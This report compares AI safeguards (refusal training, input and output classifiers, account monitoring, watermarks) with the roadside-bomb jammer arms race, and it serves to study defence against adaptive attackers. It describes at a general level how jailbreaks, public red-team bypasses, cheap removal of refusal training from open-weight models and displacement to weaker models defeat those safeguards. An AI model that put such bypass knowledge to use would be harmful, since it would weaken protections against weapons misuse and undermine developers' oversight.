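# AI safeguards against adaptive adversaries, and what the roadside-bomb arms race teaches about them

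## Cycles of defence and adaptation, and the AI safeguards in question

AI safeguards are technical defences that a developer builds into or around an AI model to prevent misuse. They include training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests, filters that block forbidden text, and systems that look for harmful patterns across a user's account. People who want what a safeguard blocks look for a way around it, and developers then change the safeguard. Armies and police forces are familiar with this kind of contest, and the best-documented modern case is the struggle over home-made bombs in Iraq and Afghanistan after 2001.

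By late 2002 the US Navy had a radio jammer called the Acorn, which drowned out bomb trigger signals on a set of frequencies. Bombers soon switched to other frequencies, according to the Wilson Quarterly's *Calming the IED Storm*. In February 2025 the AI company Anthropic invited the public to try to extract chemical-weapons information from a model behind a new filter. The filter held for five days before four participants got through on the sixth and seventh, according to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025).

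Both episodes belong to a measure-countermeasure cycle, in which each side repeatedly responds to the other's last change. *Technology Strategies for Homeland Security* (Jackson, 2009) treats the contest between terrorist groups and security forces as coevolution, with each side trying to shape the other's behaviour. This contest differs from ordinary safety engineering because it involves an adaptive adversary, an attacker who observes a defence and changes method in response. Unlike a river held back by a levee, bombers can learn about a jammer and adapt to it, so the jammer's performance in its first month may be a poor guide to its performance in the twelfth.

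In *Breaching the Fortress Wall* (2007), Brian Jackson and eight co-authors at RAND, a US policy research organisation, studied how Palestinian groups, Jemaah Islamiyah in Southeast Asia, the Tamil Tigers in Sri Lanka and the Provisional IRA adapted to defensive technologies. They found four basic responses. The groups changed how they operated, changed their own technology, attacked the defence itself, or moved to a method or target that the defence did not cover, which is called displacement. Displacement makes defences hard to judge, because a barrier can stop every attack where it stands while the total number of attacks barely falls. Similarly, someone blocked by one AI company's filter can take the same request to a model with a weaker filter.

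The attacker does not necessarily win a cycle of defence and adaptation. Shachtman (2011) recounts in *The Secret History of Iraq's Invisible War* how US forces upgraded their jammers several times and eventually deprived Iraqi insurgents of the remote-controlled bomb. The Pentagon bought more than 50,000 jammers for over $17 billion.

### Roadside bombs and the creation of JIEDDO

An improvised explosive device (IED) is a home-made bomb. In Iraq and Afghanistan, most IEDs lay beside or under a road, though military counts also include car bombs and suicide attacks. US forces had not faced this old weapon on such a scale before. *Warfighter Support* (2009), a report by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, records 22 incidents against coalition forces in Iraq in June 2003, more than 600 in June 2004 and more than 2,000 in June 2006.

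At first, Army units worked out their own tactics against roadside bombs and shared them with neighbouring units, while the Marine Corps ran a separate effort. GAO describes the coordination between them as informal and ad hoc. The military had little dedicated money, too few jammers and robots, and no process for buying new equipment quickly. Some jammers interfered with the troops' own radios. In late 2003 the Army set up a task force with $20 million and no authority outside the Army. In June 2004 the head of US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, asked for an effort modelled on the Manhattan Project to find a technical solution. The Pentagon enlarged the task force twice, but its temporary status made it hard to attract and keep qualified people. In February 2006 the Pentagon made it permanent as the Joint IED Defeat Organization (JIEDDO), with a budget of nearly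 $3.7 billion.

JIEDDO's job was to lead and coordinate all the Pentagon's work against IEDs. By the end of fiscal year 2009, Congress had given it more than $16 billion. Its adversary could, in GAO's words, "rapidly respond to countermeasures".

### The layers around a hosted model

A hosted model runs on computers that its developer controls. Users send requests over the internet and get back only the answers, so the developer can place defences before and after the model as well as inside it.

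An input filter checks each request first. The filter is a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, and it blocks requests that fall into a forbidden one. Anthropic bases its categories on a written list of principles it calls a constitution, which allows recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. The company has its model, Claude, write many sample requests and answers across the permitted and forbidden categories, varies their language and style, and trains the classifiers on them. When a new kind of attack appears, the company can revise the constitution and retrain the classifiers.

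If the request passes, it reaches the model, which the developer has trained to decline harmful requests. This defence, called refusal training, works through the model's own behaviour rather than a separate program. A jailbreak is any input technique that gets a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. A universal jailbreak can be reused for most forbidden requests in a domain, so it is far more useful to an attacker than one that extracts a single answer.

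An output filter then checks the model's answer before the user sees it. It can catch answers that look harmful even when the request looked innocent. In the rest of this report, "jailbreak filter" means the input and output filters together.

Account-level monitoring is slower but covers more activity. A misuse classifier flags harmful use across many conversations or accounts, and staff can then review, restrict or ban an account. Someone may set off a filter forty times in an evening without sending any single message that proves bad intent, but the pattern is clear from the account's history. Monitoring also makes each failed attempt riskier, because the attacker may lose the account.

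Developers call the full set of safeguards defence-in-depth. As Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* explains, it is often drawn as slices of Swiss cheese, with each slice covering the holes in the one before. The picture suits accidents better than adversaries, because an adaptive attacker searches for a path where the holes line up. The International AI Safety Report (2025), an expert assessment led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found that sophisticated attackers still got past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. If the attempts were independent, each would succeed only about 7% of the time. Real attackers learn from their failures, so the attempts are not independent, but the calculation shows why an attack success rate means little without the number of attempts allowed.

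The layers vary greatly in strength. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, states that the institute's testers had found a universal jailbreak for every system they had examined. It also found that some systems were far harder to break than others, and that requests about biological weapons were generally much better defended against than other kinds. Robustness seemed to depend on how much work the developer had put into the defences, and more capable models were not reliably more robust.

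### Watermarks and open-weight models

A watermark is a hidden statistical or visual signal that marks text or an image as AI-generated. In text it is typically a slight bias in word choice, too faint for a reader to notice, which a detector with the right key can measure. A watermark does not block content, but it can help someone label a fake photograph or trace the source of mass messages after the content has left the developer's control. Unlike a jailbreaker, an adversary trying to defeat a watermark must alter the content until the detector misses the signal, while keeping the content good enough to use.

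Anyone can download, run and modify the parameters, or weights, of an open-weight model. The developer's filters and account monitoring no longer apply once the model is on a user's own machine. Refusal training remains in the downloaded weights, but the UK AI Security Institute reports that basic techniques remove it cheaply. The developer also cannot patch a weakness in copies that other people hold. The institute saw early evidence that leaving certain harmful material out of the training data can keep a model from acquiring dangerous abilities, though it was unclear how precise or effective this method would be in practice.

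This matters more because open-weight models are not far behind. The institute, citing outside data, put the gap with the leading closed models at four to eight months. A would-be misuser who switches to an open-weight model therefore loses some capability, but that loss shrinks over time. The institute still thinks the strongest hosted models are worth defending, because good safeguards delay the moment when a dangerous capability becomes cheap and widely available. It calls this delay an "adaptation buffer", during which defenders can use the same capability and governments can prepare.

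### Time, cost and harm

Time to defeat is how long a defence lasts until a documented adaptation beats it. It can be measured in expert hours or calendar days, so any figure needs a unit. Expert hours measure effort. The UK AI Security Institute needed 10 minutes of expert time to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in one model, and more than 7 hours for another model released six months later. Calendar days measure how long the defence lasted, which depends on how many people were trying to beat it. The filter that was defeated in Anthropic's public test lasted less than a week, but participants spent a combined total of roughly 3,700 hours on it. Either number alone would make the filter look too weak or too strong.

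Each side's costs determine whether it can keep adapting. RAND advises governments to compare the price of a defensive technology with the price of countering it. If countering it is cheap, the attacker has the advantage, however clever the technology is. For AI safeguards, the research organisation FAR.AI has begun to measure the attacker's costs in dollars. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports tests of four leading models under identical conditions in July 2026. Testers broke the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each, but did not break those of Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The defender must pay for computing power and staff, and must also account for false positives, the harmless requests that a filter blocks. An early version of Anthropic's filter resisted attack very well but refused so many harmless questions that the company considered it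 impractical to deploy.

People care most about how much harm still gets through, and the other two quantities are poor substitutes for it. A defence may have stopped most attackers even if some beat it within a week, while one that nobody has beaten may have sent them all elsewhere. With AI, a model's compliance also doesn't necessarily create danger, since an answer that breaks the rules may be wrong, or useless to a novice. The UK AI Security Institute gives this warning about its own results.

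### A first bypass and routine use

A tester who announces a jailbreak has shown that the safeguard can fail. For the failure to matter outside the test, the method has to work on new questions and keep working after the developer responds. Other people also have to learn the method and be able to tell whether the answers they get are correct.

Anthropic says its public test was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader told participants at once whether an answer contained enough detail to count, whereas a real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out. The company also left the filter unchanged all week, whereas in normal service it could have investigated suspicious accounts and retrained the classifiers. Anthropic has an obvious interest in making this argument, but both differences are real. Other differences favour a real attacker. Contestants had to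 get detailed answers to eight separate questions, and a criminal may need only one. Contestants also reported what they found, while a criminal would keep quiet, so the developer would not know what to repair.

Xander Davies, who leads the safeguards team at what is now the UK AI Security Institute, argues in *Safeguards in 2025+* (2025) that preventing jailbreaks for ever will probably prove too hard, and that a more tractable aim is to make persistent malicious access harder by finding and closing each new jailbreak quickly. Similarly, in the roadside-bomb campaign in Iraq, a trick that one insurgent cell discovered became a military problem when the others took it up. A senior US defence official counted at least 160 such cells, according to *The single most effective weapon against our deployed forces* (Atkinson, 2007), a Washington Post investigation.

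### Why the two records differ

Armies count bombs closely because bombs are hard to miss. Atkinson reports that by September 2007 US military sources had recorded more than 81,000 IED attacks in Iraq, and that the bombs had killed or wounded 21,200 Americans. Daily tallies included devices that soldiers found before they went off, so the record covers some failed attacks as well as successful ones. Specialist teams collected evidence from the scenes. There are also figures for Iraqi civilians, but these are estimates and surely rougher.

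Most AI misuse leaves no comparable trace. A successful jailbreak has, by definition, passed the filters meant to detect it, and the conversation may look ordinary to the developer. Any resulting harm happens elsewhere, perhaps months later, with nothing to connect it to a chat log. If the user ran an open-weight model at home, the developer has no log at all. IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, a summary of the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, notes that misuse of open-weight models is especially hard to prevent and trace. Developers can publish the misuse they catch, but nobody knows what share of the total it represents.

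The harm done by roadside bombs is well measured, but the time insurgents took to defeat each countermeasure often is not. Public accounts tend to describe them as adapting "soon" or "before long". For AI safeguards, testers can report the time to defeat to the minute, but estimates of the harm are mostly guesswork.

The analogy between roadside bombs and AI safeguards has to be tested point by point. Published work more often compares AI safeguards with cybersecurity. In *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?*, Williams-King, Le and colleagues (2025) describe an arms race in which developers patch one jailbreak at a time while bloggers with few resources keep finding new ones. They cite a simple phrase that overrode developers' instructions to OpenAI's models for 22 months. Drawing on software security, they argue that a defender cannot stay ahead while new attacks require far fewer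 resources than new defences. They predicted that attackers would keep winning until developers found more principled designs. The rise from minutes to hours in the UK tests, and the two models that held in July 2026, suggest that heavy investment in layered filters can shift the balance further than that prediction implies, at least for the best-defended models.

In several ways, AI safeguards resemble cybersecurity more closely than they resemble defences against roadside bombs. A jailbreak, like a software exploit, can be copied for free and tried from a safe distance, whereas a bomber needs materials and risks his life. A developer can update a hosted model for every user at once, while an army must fit each new jammer to thousands of vehicles. A filter also has to let through a vast number of legitimate requests, some of them very close to the forbidden ones. Jammers pose an only loosely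 similar problem when they interfere with friendly radios. The bomb record is still useful because it covers years of attacks, casualties and spending in a single contest against people who kept adapting.

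## Radio jammers against roadside bombs in Iraq

A jammer interferes with the radio signal a bomber uses to set off a roadside bomb, so the vehicle carrying the jammer can drive past, but the bomb stays live. Jamming was the most expensive part of the US technical effort against roadside bombs in Iraq. Between 2002 and 2008, US forces repeatedly modified or replaced their jammers, first because bombers changed signals and then because many bombers stopped using radio.

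### The Acorn and the Warlock Green

American troops went into Afghanistan in 2001 with only a few short-range jammers to protect them from IEDs, according to the Wilson Quarterly. Tom Vanden Brook reported in USA Today that some soldiers made their own jammers from toy controls (*Bomb jamming also zaps radio signals*, 2007).

The Navy's Acorn, which followed in late 2002, drowned out trigger signals with what Ross Anderson's textbook chapter *Electronic and Information Warfare* calls noise jamming or barrage jamming. A barrage jammer's designers need to know very little about the signal they want to block except the range of frequencies in which it will appear. Once bombers transmitted outside that range, the Acorn could no longer block their signals. Widening the range was a poor remedy, because a transmitter that spreads the same power over more frequencies puts less into each. The Wilson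 Quarterly says only that the bombers switched "soon". The Army was adapting a different system during 2003, which suggests that the Acorn worked for perhaps a year, though the Army may have wanted something better in any case.

The Army started with Shortstop, a device that made incoming artillery and mortar shells explode too early. StrategyPage (2005), a military news site, described the technology as an orphan programme left over from the Cold War, about twelve years old and never well funded. In 2003, engineers quickly modified it for use against radio-controlled bombs and called the result Warlock. Warlock Red was the cheaper and more common model, while Warlock Green covered more frequencies at longer range.

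Accounts disagree about what Warlock Green did to a bomb. According to the Wilson Quarterly, it found the trigger frequency and exploded the bomb early, much as Shortstop did with shells. An Army official quoted in *More on Warlock's Tricks* (2004), a Military.com post, said that it only intercepted the signal, so the bomb never received it. The official's version is probably right. *The Joint Improvised Explosive Device Defeat Organization* (2008), the House Armed Services Committee's investigative report on JIEDDO, also describes jammers as leaving the bomb intact, and warns that it could then kill someone else. The official added that attackers would believe their signal had gone through. If so, a bomber could not easily tell jamming from a fault in his bomb, and he might have needed many failures, or news from other cells, to learn what was stopping him.

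Warlock Green reacted to particular signals, and engineers could change which ones, so it could keep working after some signal changes that would have defeated the Acorn. StrategyPage reported in January 2005 that engineers were constantly updating the equipment as bombers adopted new kinds of wireless gear. But Red and Green each covered only certain frequency bands, and a signal outside a set's bands presumably required new hardware. AI developers face a similar choice between a list of forbidden words, which a rephrased request can evade, and a classifier that they can retrain on the rephrasing.

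### Orders, bypasses and upgrades

StrategyPage's *Electronic Weapons* (2004) reported that the Army received 132 Warlocks in the summer of 2004 and wanted another thousand. It also stated that the device could jam all the radio signals then used to set off roadside bombs. With so few jammers, most vehicles had no protection, and bombers had little need to defeat the Warlock when they could wait for a vehicle without one. The casualty figures for that year are therefore very weak evidence of how well it worked.

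In the summer of 2004 the Army ordered 845 units of a related jammer, the Warlock-S, from TMC Design. It was apparently a separate design from Red and Green. *Buying Regs Gumming Up IED Fight* (2005), a Military.com post that relays Wall Street Journal reporting, recounts that insurgents found a way around the Warlock-S and that TMC took a plan for an upgrade to the Army in March 2005. Insurgents therefore defeated it within about ten months of the signing of the contract, and sooner than that after the first set reached Iraq. This is the best-dated defeat in the early part of the arms race, though only the outer limits are known. The Army was still working through its purchasing rules when TMC had an upgrade to propose, and the Journal criticized the Pentagon for buying through a "slow-moving 20th-century procurement system".

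A defence industry executive told Shachtman that insurgents had been able to "outstrip" every countermeasure the military fielded, Warlock especially. The Army responded by buying more jammers and better ones. In March 2005 its vice chief of staff, General Richard Cody, announced the purchase of more than 8,000 but warned that they were "no silver bullet", according to *Army Snaps Up Jammers* (2005). Early Warlocks had filled a Humvee, the Army's standard light vehicle. By 2006, according to *Warlock's Magic Everywhere* (2006), troops had a smaller vehicle set called Warlock Combo and a walkie-talkie-sized jammer called Warlock Blue, which soldiers wore at checkpoints to protect against car bombs.

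Warlock Duke succeeded Warlock Green in about 2006. According to the Wilson Quarterly, it arrived after JIEDDO received its multibillion-dollar budget and could detect and jam bomb signals with unprecedented specificity. Other systems at least as sophisticated soon followed. For JCREW 2.1, a later vehicle jammer, Defense Industry Daily lists a November 2010 order for 425 kits to upgrade a single frequency band on sets already in Afghanistan. By then the military could extend part of a jammer's coverage without replacing the whole machine, an ability the Acorn had most obviously lacked. The bombers' best-documented response to this generation of jammers was to avoid radio triggers.

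The number of jammers had also grown. JIEDDO had fielded more than 37,000 by November 2008, the House Armed Services Committee reported, and every US military vehicle that left a base in Iraq or Afghanistan was supposed to be protected by one, though in practice some were not. Todd Bowers, a Marine who served in Afghanistan in 2009, told the Center for Public Integrity's *JIEDDO* investigation that his unit's jammers were usually broken.

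The military also jammed from the air. *Banging Trons in the Open* (2007), another Military.com post, describes a first sighting of the Navy's EA-6B Prowler, an electronic warfare aircraft, at Bagram in Afghanistan in the spring of 2004. Reporters who knew of its work against IEDs there and in Iraq held the story back at commanders' request until June 2007. This silence may have made it harder for bombers to work out what was blocking them. The air jamming also makes it harder to credit a particular ground jammer with a fall in radio-controlled attacks, since an aircraft overhead could have caused some of it.

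### Wires, pressure and armour

Jammers have no effect on bombs detonated without a radio signal. In October 2004, StrategyPage predicted that widespread use of Warlock jammers would push bombers back to detonating by wire, making the bombs harder to place and the person setting them off more likely to be captured or killed.

The forecast came true within six months. Insurgents had quickly gone back to wires after radio jamming succeeded, according to military briefing papers for US commanders that The Washington Times (2005) obtained. This displacement required no invention, since the bombers returned to an older method that they had set aside because radio was more convenient. *Warlock's Magic Everywhere* also lists bombs with pressure or infrared triggers as immune to jamming. The victim sets off these bombs, so nobody has to stay and watch the road, and switching to them exposed the bomber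 less than using a wire did.

US forces then had to defend against each of these methods separately. The House Armed Services Committee describes the Wolf Collar, a vehicle attachment that rakes up command wires, and the Rhino, which sets off certain bombs before the vehicle reaches them. Troops still needed the jammer, because bombers could have gone back to radio if the jamming had stopped. Each countermeasure had to stay in service after the bombers had moved on, so the defenders' list of equipment grew with every adaptation, while a bomber needed only one method that worked on a given day.

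Vehicle armour complements jammers because it protects the crew however the bomber triggers the device. HistoryNet describes a pressure-triggered bomb that hit a Humvee. The armour kept all four men inside alive, though one needed surgery. Bombers responded to armour with more powerful weapons. Some buried charges large enough to overturn even an MRAP, a heavy vehicle the military bought to survive mines and ambushes. Others used explosively formed penetrators, which the House committee describes as more sophisticated and more lethal than ordinary IEDs. The committee worried that each cheap change to a bomb's trigger or strength could force the United States to spend heavily again on jammers or armour.

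Jamming still put bombers at a disadvantage when it forced them to give up radio triggers. A bomber with a transmitter can choose his distance and leave easily, but one using a wire has to stay connected to the attack site. How much this reduced the number of attacks is unclear, and bombers planted far more devices in 2006 than in 2004.

### Interference with American radios

The jammers also blocked signals that US troops needed. According to Pentagon records that Vanden Brook cited in January 2007, jammers could "cause the loss of all communications" for American forces in the area. A patrol in a city might then be unable to find out where enemy or friendly forces were. John Pike, a defence analyst, told Vanden Brook that the problem was hard to solve because bombers can use any frequency that troops can use to talk.

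Bombers' adaptations made the jammers interfere more with troops' own radios. Lieutenant General James Mattis of the Marine Corps told Congress in 2005 that troops had at first kept jammer power low enough to spare their radios. As detonators became more sophisticated, the jammers needed more power and could no longer avoid disrupting the radios. An AI developer can face the same problem when new jailbreaks push it to make a filter stricter, because the stricter filter also blocks more harmless requests from ordinary users.

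Urgent Communications' *Army's jamming strategy blows up* reported that the jammers also interfered with drones, and according to the Wilson Quarterly, some jammed each other. Stu Timerman, who directed the Army's Spectrum Management Office, told Urgent Communications that the Army had rushed jammers out because soldiers were "getting killed left and right", and that better designs and procedures had since improved matters. His defence is reasonable, since an army losing soldiers every day could hardly have delayed until it had a jammer that didn't disrupt its own radios.

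The jammers were still interfering with friendly radios in January 2007, when the Pentagon published an urgent request for radios that could operate alongside them. Refitting existing radios was slow and expensive, and the jammers were usable only if someone managed the frequencies around them. From the start of that year, the Army therefore also required every battalion going to war to have an electronic warfare operator, whose work included dealing with bombs and keeping friendly communications open.

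### Whether jamming reduced the losses

Supporters of jamming point first to lower casualties. In March 2005 Cody credited jammers with helping to bring about a 40% drop in casualties from IEDs. Shachtman went further in a radio interview, WBEZ's *U.S. Military Searches For A Device To Stop IEDs*. He said the jammers took about four years to work, and once they did, the number of soldiers hurt by bombs fell from 1,000 a month to a dozen. He had recently visited ITT, the contractor that designed most of the jammers, though his account also covers the failures. StrategyPage's *Electronic Weapons* (2019) more cautiously calls the whole effort against IEDs a "qualified success" as of 2011.

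The published totals show how uneven the path was.

| Date | Cumulative US casualties from IEDs | Source |
|---|---|---|
| May 2004 | about 2,000 wounded, in Iraq | Wilson Quarterly |
| May 2005 | more than 7,700 | Wilson Quarterly |
| End of 2006 | roughly double the May 2005 figure | Wilson Quarterly |
| January 2007 | more than 1,000 killed and 11,000 wounded | Vanden Brook |
| September 2007 | 21,200 killed or wounded, in Iraq | Atkinson |

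The totals for the winter of 2006–07 differ by about 3,000, so the sources evidently counted differently, and any rate drawn from them is rough. By the Wilson Quarterly's figures, bombs caused about 475 casualties a month in the year to May 2005 and about 400 a month from then until the end of 2006. Cody's 40% drop may have been real over a shorter period, but it did not last. GAO's monthly count of incidents more than tripled between June 2004 and June 2006. Monthly casualties did not triple, so the average bomb was doing much less damage.

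JIEDDO and the office of the Secretary of Defense made this argument with a single figure, the number of IEDs it took to cause one American casualty. That number had been rising steadily in Iraq, so insurgents had to work harder for each person they killed or wounded. The measure has an advantage over a plain casualty count because it does not make the defence look worse when the enemy simply plants more bombs.

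The House investigators found two faults with using bombs per casualty as a measure. Armour, better surveillance and tips from Iraqis could all raise the number without any help from jammers. The ratio can also improve while losses get worse. Suppose insurgents plant 600 bombs in one month and cause 300 casualties, then plant 2,000 in a later month and cause 500. The number of bombs per casualty has doubled from two to four, yet 200 more people are dead or hurt. The ratio can help an army judge whether its equipment protects a vehicle from a given bomb, but it is a poor guide to whether the IED has lost its influence on the war, which was how the Pentagon defined success.

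By late 2008 IED incidents in Iraq had fallen sharply, but so had every other form of violence. The House Armed Services Committee listed other possible causes besides JIEDDO's work: a new counterinsurgency strategy, more effective Iraqi security forces, the ceasefire declared by the Shia militia leader Muqtada al-Sadr, and the Anbar Awakening, in which Sunni tribes turned against al-Qaeda in Iraq. The investigators acknowledged that jammers had contributed to the fight, but objected that JIEDDO could not connect any specific initiative to its measures of success, so it was "impossible to demonstrate" which programmes worked, or how well. Without that knowledge, JIEDDO could not move money from weak programmes to strong ones.

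*House Questions Joint IED Success Claims*, a news article on the investigation, reported that those other factors explained the decline more than any JIEDDO effort did, though the committee had said only that they might account for it. The article's writer still thought the committee was too harsh, and argued that a country at war should pay for many doubtful schemes in the hope that one of them saves lives. That is a fair argument for spending the money, but it does not address the finding that nobody could tell which schemes had saved lives.

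The timing also makes it hard to give jammers most of the credit. Bombs were still killing or wounding more than 600 Americans a month between the end of 2006 and September 2007, if the total in the Wilson Quarterly's summary of Shachtman for the first date and Atkinson's total for the second are comparable. The same summary says IEDs had become "relics" across broad areas of Iraq by the summer of 2007, but the steep national decline seems to have come mostly after September. By then, the new strategy and the local truces were taking hold, and thousands of jammers had been in service for two years. In Afghanistan, where bombers relied more on devices without radio, attacks were rising over the same period.

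Jammers very probably saved many lives on the vehicles that carried them. Military briefings recorded that bombers stopped using radio control because of jamming, and the bombers would hardly have accepted the extra work and danger of wires if their radio-controlled bombs had still been going off. But the evidence does not show that jammers caused the collapse in IED casualties across Iraq, and the reported fall from 1,000 a month to a dozen is far too large to credit to them alone.

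Part of the difficulty was that when a jammer worked, the troops it protected might never know there had been a bomb, as the House committee noted. An AI filter has the opposite problem, because it can log every request it blocks but not the ones it fails to recognise. JIEDDO could have partly overcome the difficulty with jammers by recording which kinds of trigger bombers were using and comparing changes in the mix with the date each new countermeasure arrived. It had only recently begun to do so when the committee reported in November 2008, about five years after the first Warlocks.

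## What nine years of Afghan bomb records show about adaptation

Investigators in Iraq could not tell which countermeasures had saved lives, partly because the available totals mixed the effects of equipment, strategy and local truces. Military records from Afghanistan are detailed enough to answer the narrower question of whether a bomb in 2014 was any less likely to explode, or to hurt someone when it did, than a bomb in 2006. *Insurgent Learning* (Trebbi, Weese and colleagues, 2017) found that bombs used against coalition troops were no less likely to do either, although the United States had spent billions of dollars a year on countermeasures in between. The journal version (Trebbi, Weese and colleagues, 2020) kept that result.

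### What the records cover

The records come from a US Central Command database that gives each event's location to within several metres and its time to within the hour. They cover 94,679 events from January 2006 to November 2014. Bombs exploded in 36,681 of these events. In another 43,420, troops or police neutralised a bomb before it could explode. The other 14,578 were discoveries of weapons caches. Explosions made up 39% of all events, or 46% if the caches are left out.

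For each explosion, the database also lists the target and the worst outcome: no harm, vehicle damage, injury or death. Coalition forces were the target in 42% of explosions, Afghan soldiers and police in about 30%, and civilians in 13%. Most of the rest, such as attacks on bridges, did not target people.

These figures allow two separate measures of how well the bombs worked. The detonation rate is the share of known bombs that exploded, which searches and detectors should lower. The casualty rate is the share of explosions that killed or wounded someone, which armour should lower. JIEDDO's favourite measure, the number of bombs per American casualty, combined the two. None of these three measures rises merely because insurgents plant more bombs.

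### Detonation and casualty rates

Trebbi and his co-authors estimated how each rate changed from year to year, comparing bombs in the same part of the country and the same calendar month. The month matters because the detonation rate dipped every winter, when most full-time fighters left for Pakistan. The researchers attribute the dip to the absence of the best bombmakers and the people most skilled at placing bombs. If they are right, skill noticeably affected how often bombs worked.

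After adjustment for the seasons, the records show no fall in the detonation rate. One statistical method showed no detectable trend, and another showed a slight rise, equivalent to a change from 37% in 2006 to 40% in 2014. The most precise estimate is consistent with a decline of at most about two percentage points over the whole period.

The casualty rate for coalition troops also changed little. By one estimate, an explosion with a 30% chance of causing a coalition casualty in 2006 would have had a 32.5% chance in 2014, a difference that was not statistically significant. A simpler method gave a somewhat larger rise that was barely significant. Armoured vehicles became far more common over this period, so the rate would have been expected to fall clearly.

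Across all targets, bombs seem to have become much deadlier, with about three in four explosions causing casualties by the end. Much of that rise came because, from 2010, insurgents bombed fewer coalition troops and more Afghan forces, who generally travelled in ordinary pickup trucks. A revised draft of the study, Trebbi, Weese and colleagues (2018), separates the two groups.

| Target | Share of explosions | Yearly change in the chance of a casualty, in percentage points |
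|---|---|---|
| Coalition forces | 42% | +0.6 |
| Afghan police | 13% | +2.1 |
| Afghan army, without coalition support | 14% | +1.3 |
| Afghan army, with coalition support | 3% | −1.4 (not distinguishable from zero) |
| Civilians | 13% | +1.5 |

At least one district was an exception. Panjwai, in Kandahar province, had more than 6,600 recorded events, and its detonation rate fell by about three percentage points a year. Security forces there found more bombs before they exploded, though those that did explode were as harmful as ever. The forces had combined new equipment with foot patrols, development aid and efforts to win over residents. Trebbi and colleagues suggest that Panjwai could be a template for other campaigns. The case is encouraging, but they chose it from several hundred districts, and the data cannot separate the effects of the equipment, the patrols and the residents' help.

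### Successes that the rates can miss

Some countermeasures may have worked even though the detonation rate stayed flat. Troops might never notice a bomb they had jammed, so the database may not include those successes. The detonation rate is therefore a poor test of jammers but a better test of searching and clearing.

Changes in reporting could also have hidden some progress. The records probably lack some explosions that nobody reported, especially those that hit civilians. Trebbi and his co-authors assume that these gaps stayed much the same over time, but add that reporting probably improved. Better reporting would have added explosions to the later years and raised the recorded detonation rate, which could have offset a real improvement in clearing bombs. This bias weakens their result, although they think it makes the result more surprising.

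The casualty measure is also coarse. It counts an explosion that wounds one soldier the same as one that kills four, so armour that turned deaths into wounds would not change the simple casualty rate. A second analysis, which ranks a death above a wound, also showed no improvement for coalition troops, but it still doesn't account for how many people were killed or wounded. If armour had cut the typical toll of a fatal blast from three deaths to one, neither analysis would have shown it.

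Because of these gaps, we cannot safely conclude that the defences saved nobody. Still, it is striking that nine years of new detectors, vehicles and robots had no visible effect on either rate.

### A model in which each side learns from the other

To explain how heavy spending could leave the rates unchanged, Trebbi and colleagues built a model of a conflict between an attacker and a defender. In each period t, both sides add to a stock of capability:

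AC(t) = αAC(t−1) + γDF(t−1) + IA(t)

DF(t) = αDF(t−1) + ρAC(t−1) + IG(t)

AC is the insurgents' attacking capability and DF is the government side's defensive capability. IA and IG are their new investments in that period. Each side keeps a share α of its own capability from the previous period, and the rest goes out of date. Each side also learns from the other. The attacker gains γ units of attacking capability by studying each unit of defence from the previous period, and the defender likewise gains ρ units of defensive capability from each unit of attacking capability it has faced. α, γ and ρ are all between 0 and 1.

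The attacker's chance of success in a period is his share of the total capability:

success(t) = AC(t) / (AC(t) + DF(t))

Suppose that α, γ and ρ are all 0.5, that both sides start with no capability, and that in each period the attacker invests 1 and the defender 4. In the first period the attacker has 1 unit of capability against the defender's 4, so he succeeds 20% of the time. In the second he keeps 0.5, learns 2 from the defence and adds 1, which makes 3.5. The defender keeps 2, learns 0.5 from the attacker and adds 4, which makes 6.5. The attacker's success rate rises to 35%, even though the defender still invests four times as much.

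More than half of the attacker's second-period capability came from the defender's own investment. If he could learn nothing from the defence (γ = 0), he would have only 1.5 units against the defender's 6.5, and his success rate would fall to about 19%. In this model, secrecy helps the defender by lowering γ. That is one argument for US commanders' request that reporters stay silent about jamming from aircraft.

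For illustration, the example keeps each side's spending the same in both periods. In the paper's analysis, each side divides a fixed budget between the two periods, knowing that the other side will learn from its early spending. This choice can reverse the result. The table below gives the attacker a total budget of 1 and the defender a total of 4. Nothing carries over between periods (α is 0), both learning rates are 0.25, and both sides value the two periods equally. The learning rates are lower than before because, with the earlier values, the paper's formula puts the attacker's first-period spending above his total budget.

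| | Attacker's spending, period 1 then 2 | Defender's spending, period 1 then 2 | Attacker's success, period 1 then 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides spread their money evenly | 0.5, 0.5 | 2, 2 | 20%, 32% |
| Each side picks its best timing | 0.8, 0.2 | 1.7, 2.3 | 32%, 20% |

The attacker's success rises when spending is even and falls by the same amount when each side chooses when to spend. The defender has far more money, so the attacker would learn a great deal from its early spending, and it holds back more than half of its budget. The attacker reveals little by spending early and expects to learn from the defender later, so he spends most of his money early, which leads him to do well in the first period and badly in the second.

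The paper proves that, in this two-period case, the attacker's success stays level only if ρ divided by γ equals the square of the ratio of the defender's budget to the attacker's. If the defender's budget is four times the attacker's, the defender would have to learn sixteen times as efficiently as the attacker for that to happen. The attacker's success falls if the defender's learning advantage is smaller than that and rises if it is larger.

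This makes the model an awkward fit for Afghanistan. The United States outspent the Taliban by far more than four to one, so a steady success rate would require coalition forces to have learned far better than the insurgents, and the history of the bombs doesn't suggest that they did. In the paper's solution, the attacker's success rate in the final period also equals his share of the two sides' combined budgets. A detonation rate of 39% would then mean that the insurgents supplied 39% of all the money, which is absurd given that their bombs could cost as little as five dollars.

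The model also implies that if success stays level, both sides' spending must be growing at the same rate. Because American investment grew steeply, the 2017 version infers that the insurgents also invested substantially. The 2018 draft moves the model to a supplement and puts more weight on how little the insurgents' adaptations cost, which seems the better emphasis. The equations explain clearly how a defence can strengthen the people it is meant to stop, but the flat Afghan rates do not confirm them, since the same equations can also produce rising or falling success.

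### Wasted money or running to stand still

The flat rates may mean that the countermeasures did little. Or the countermeasures may have worked but the insurgents adapted, in which case the rates would have climbed if the coalition had stopped investing.

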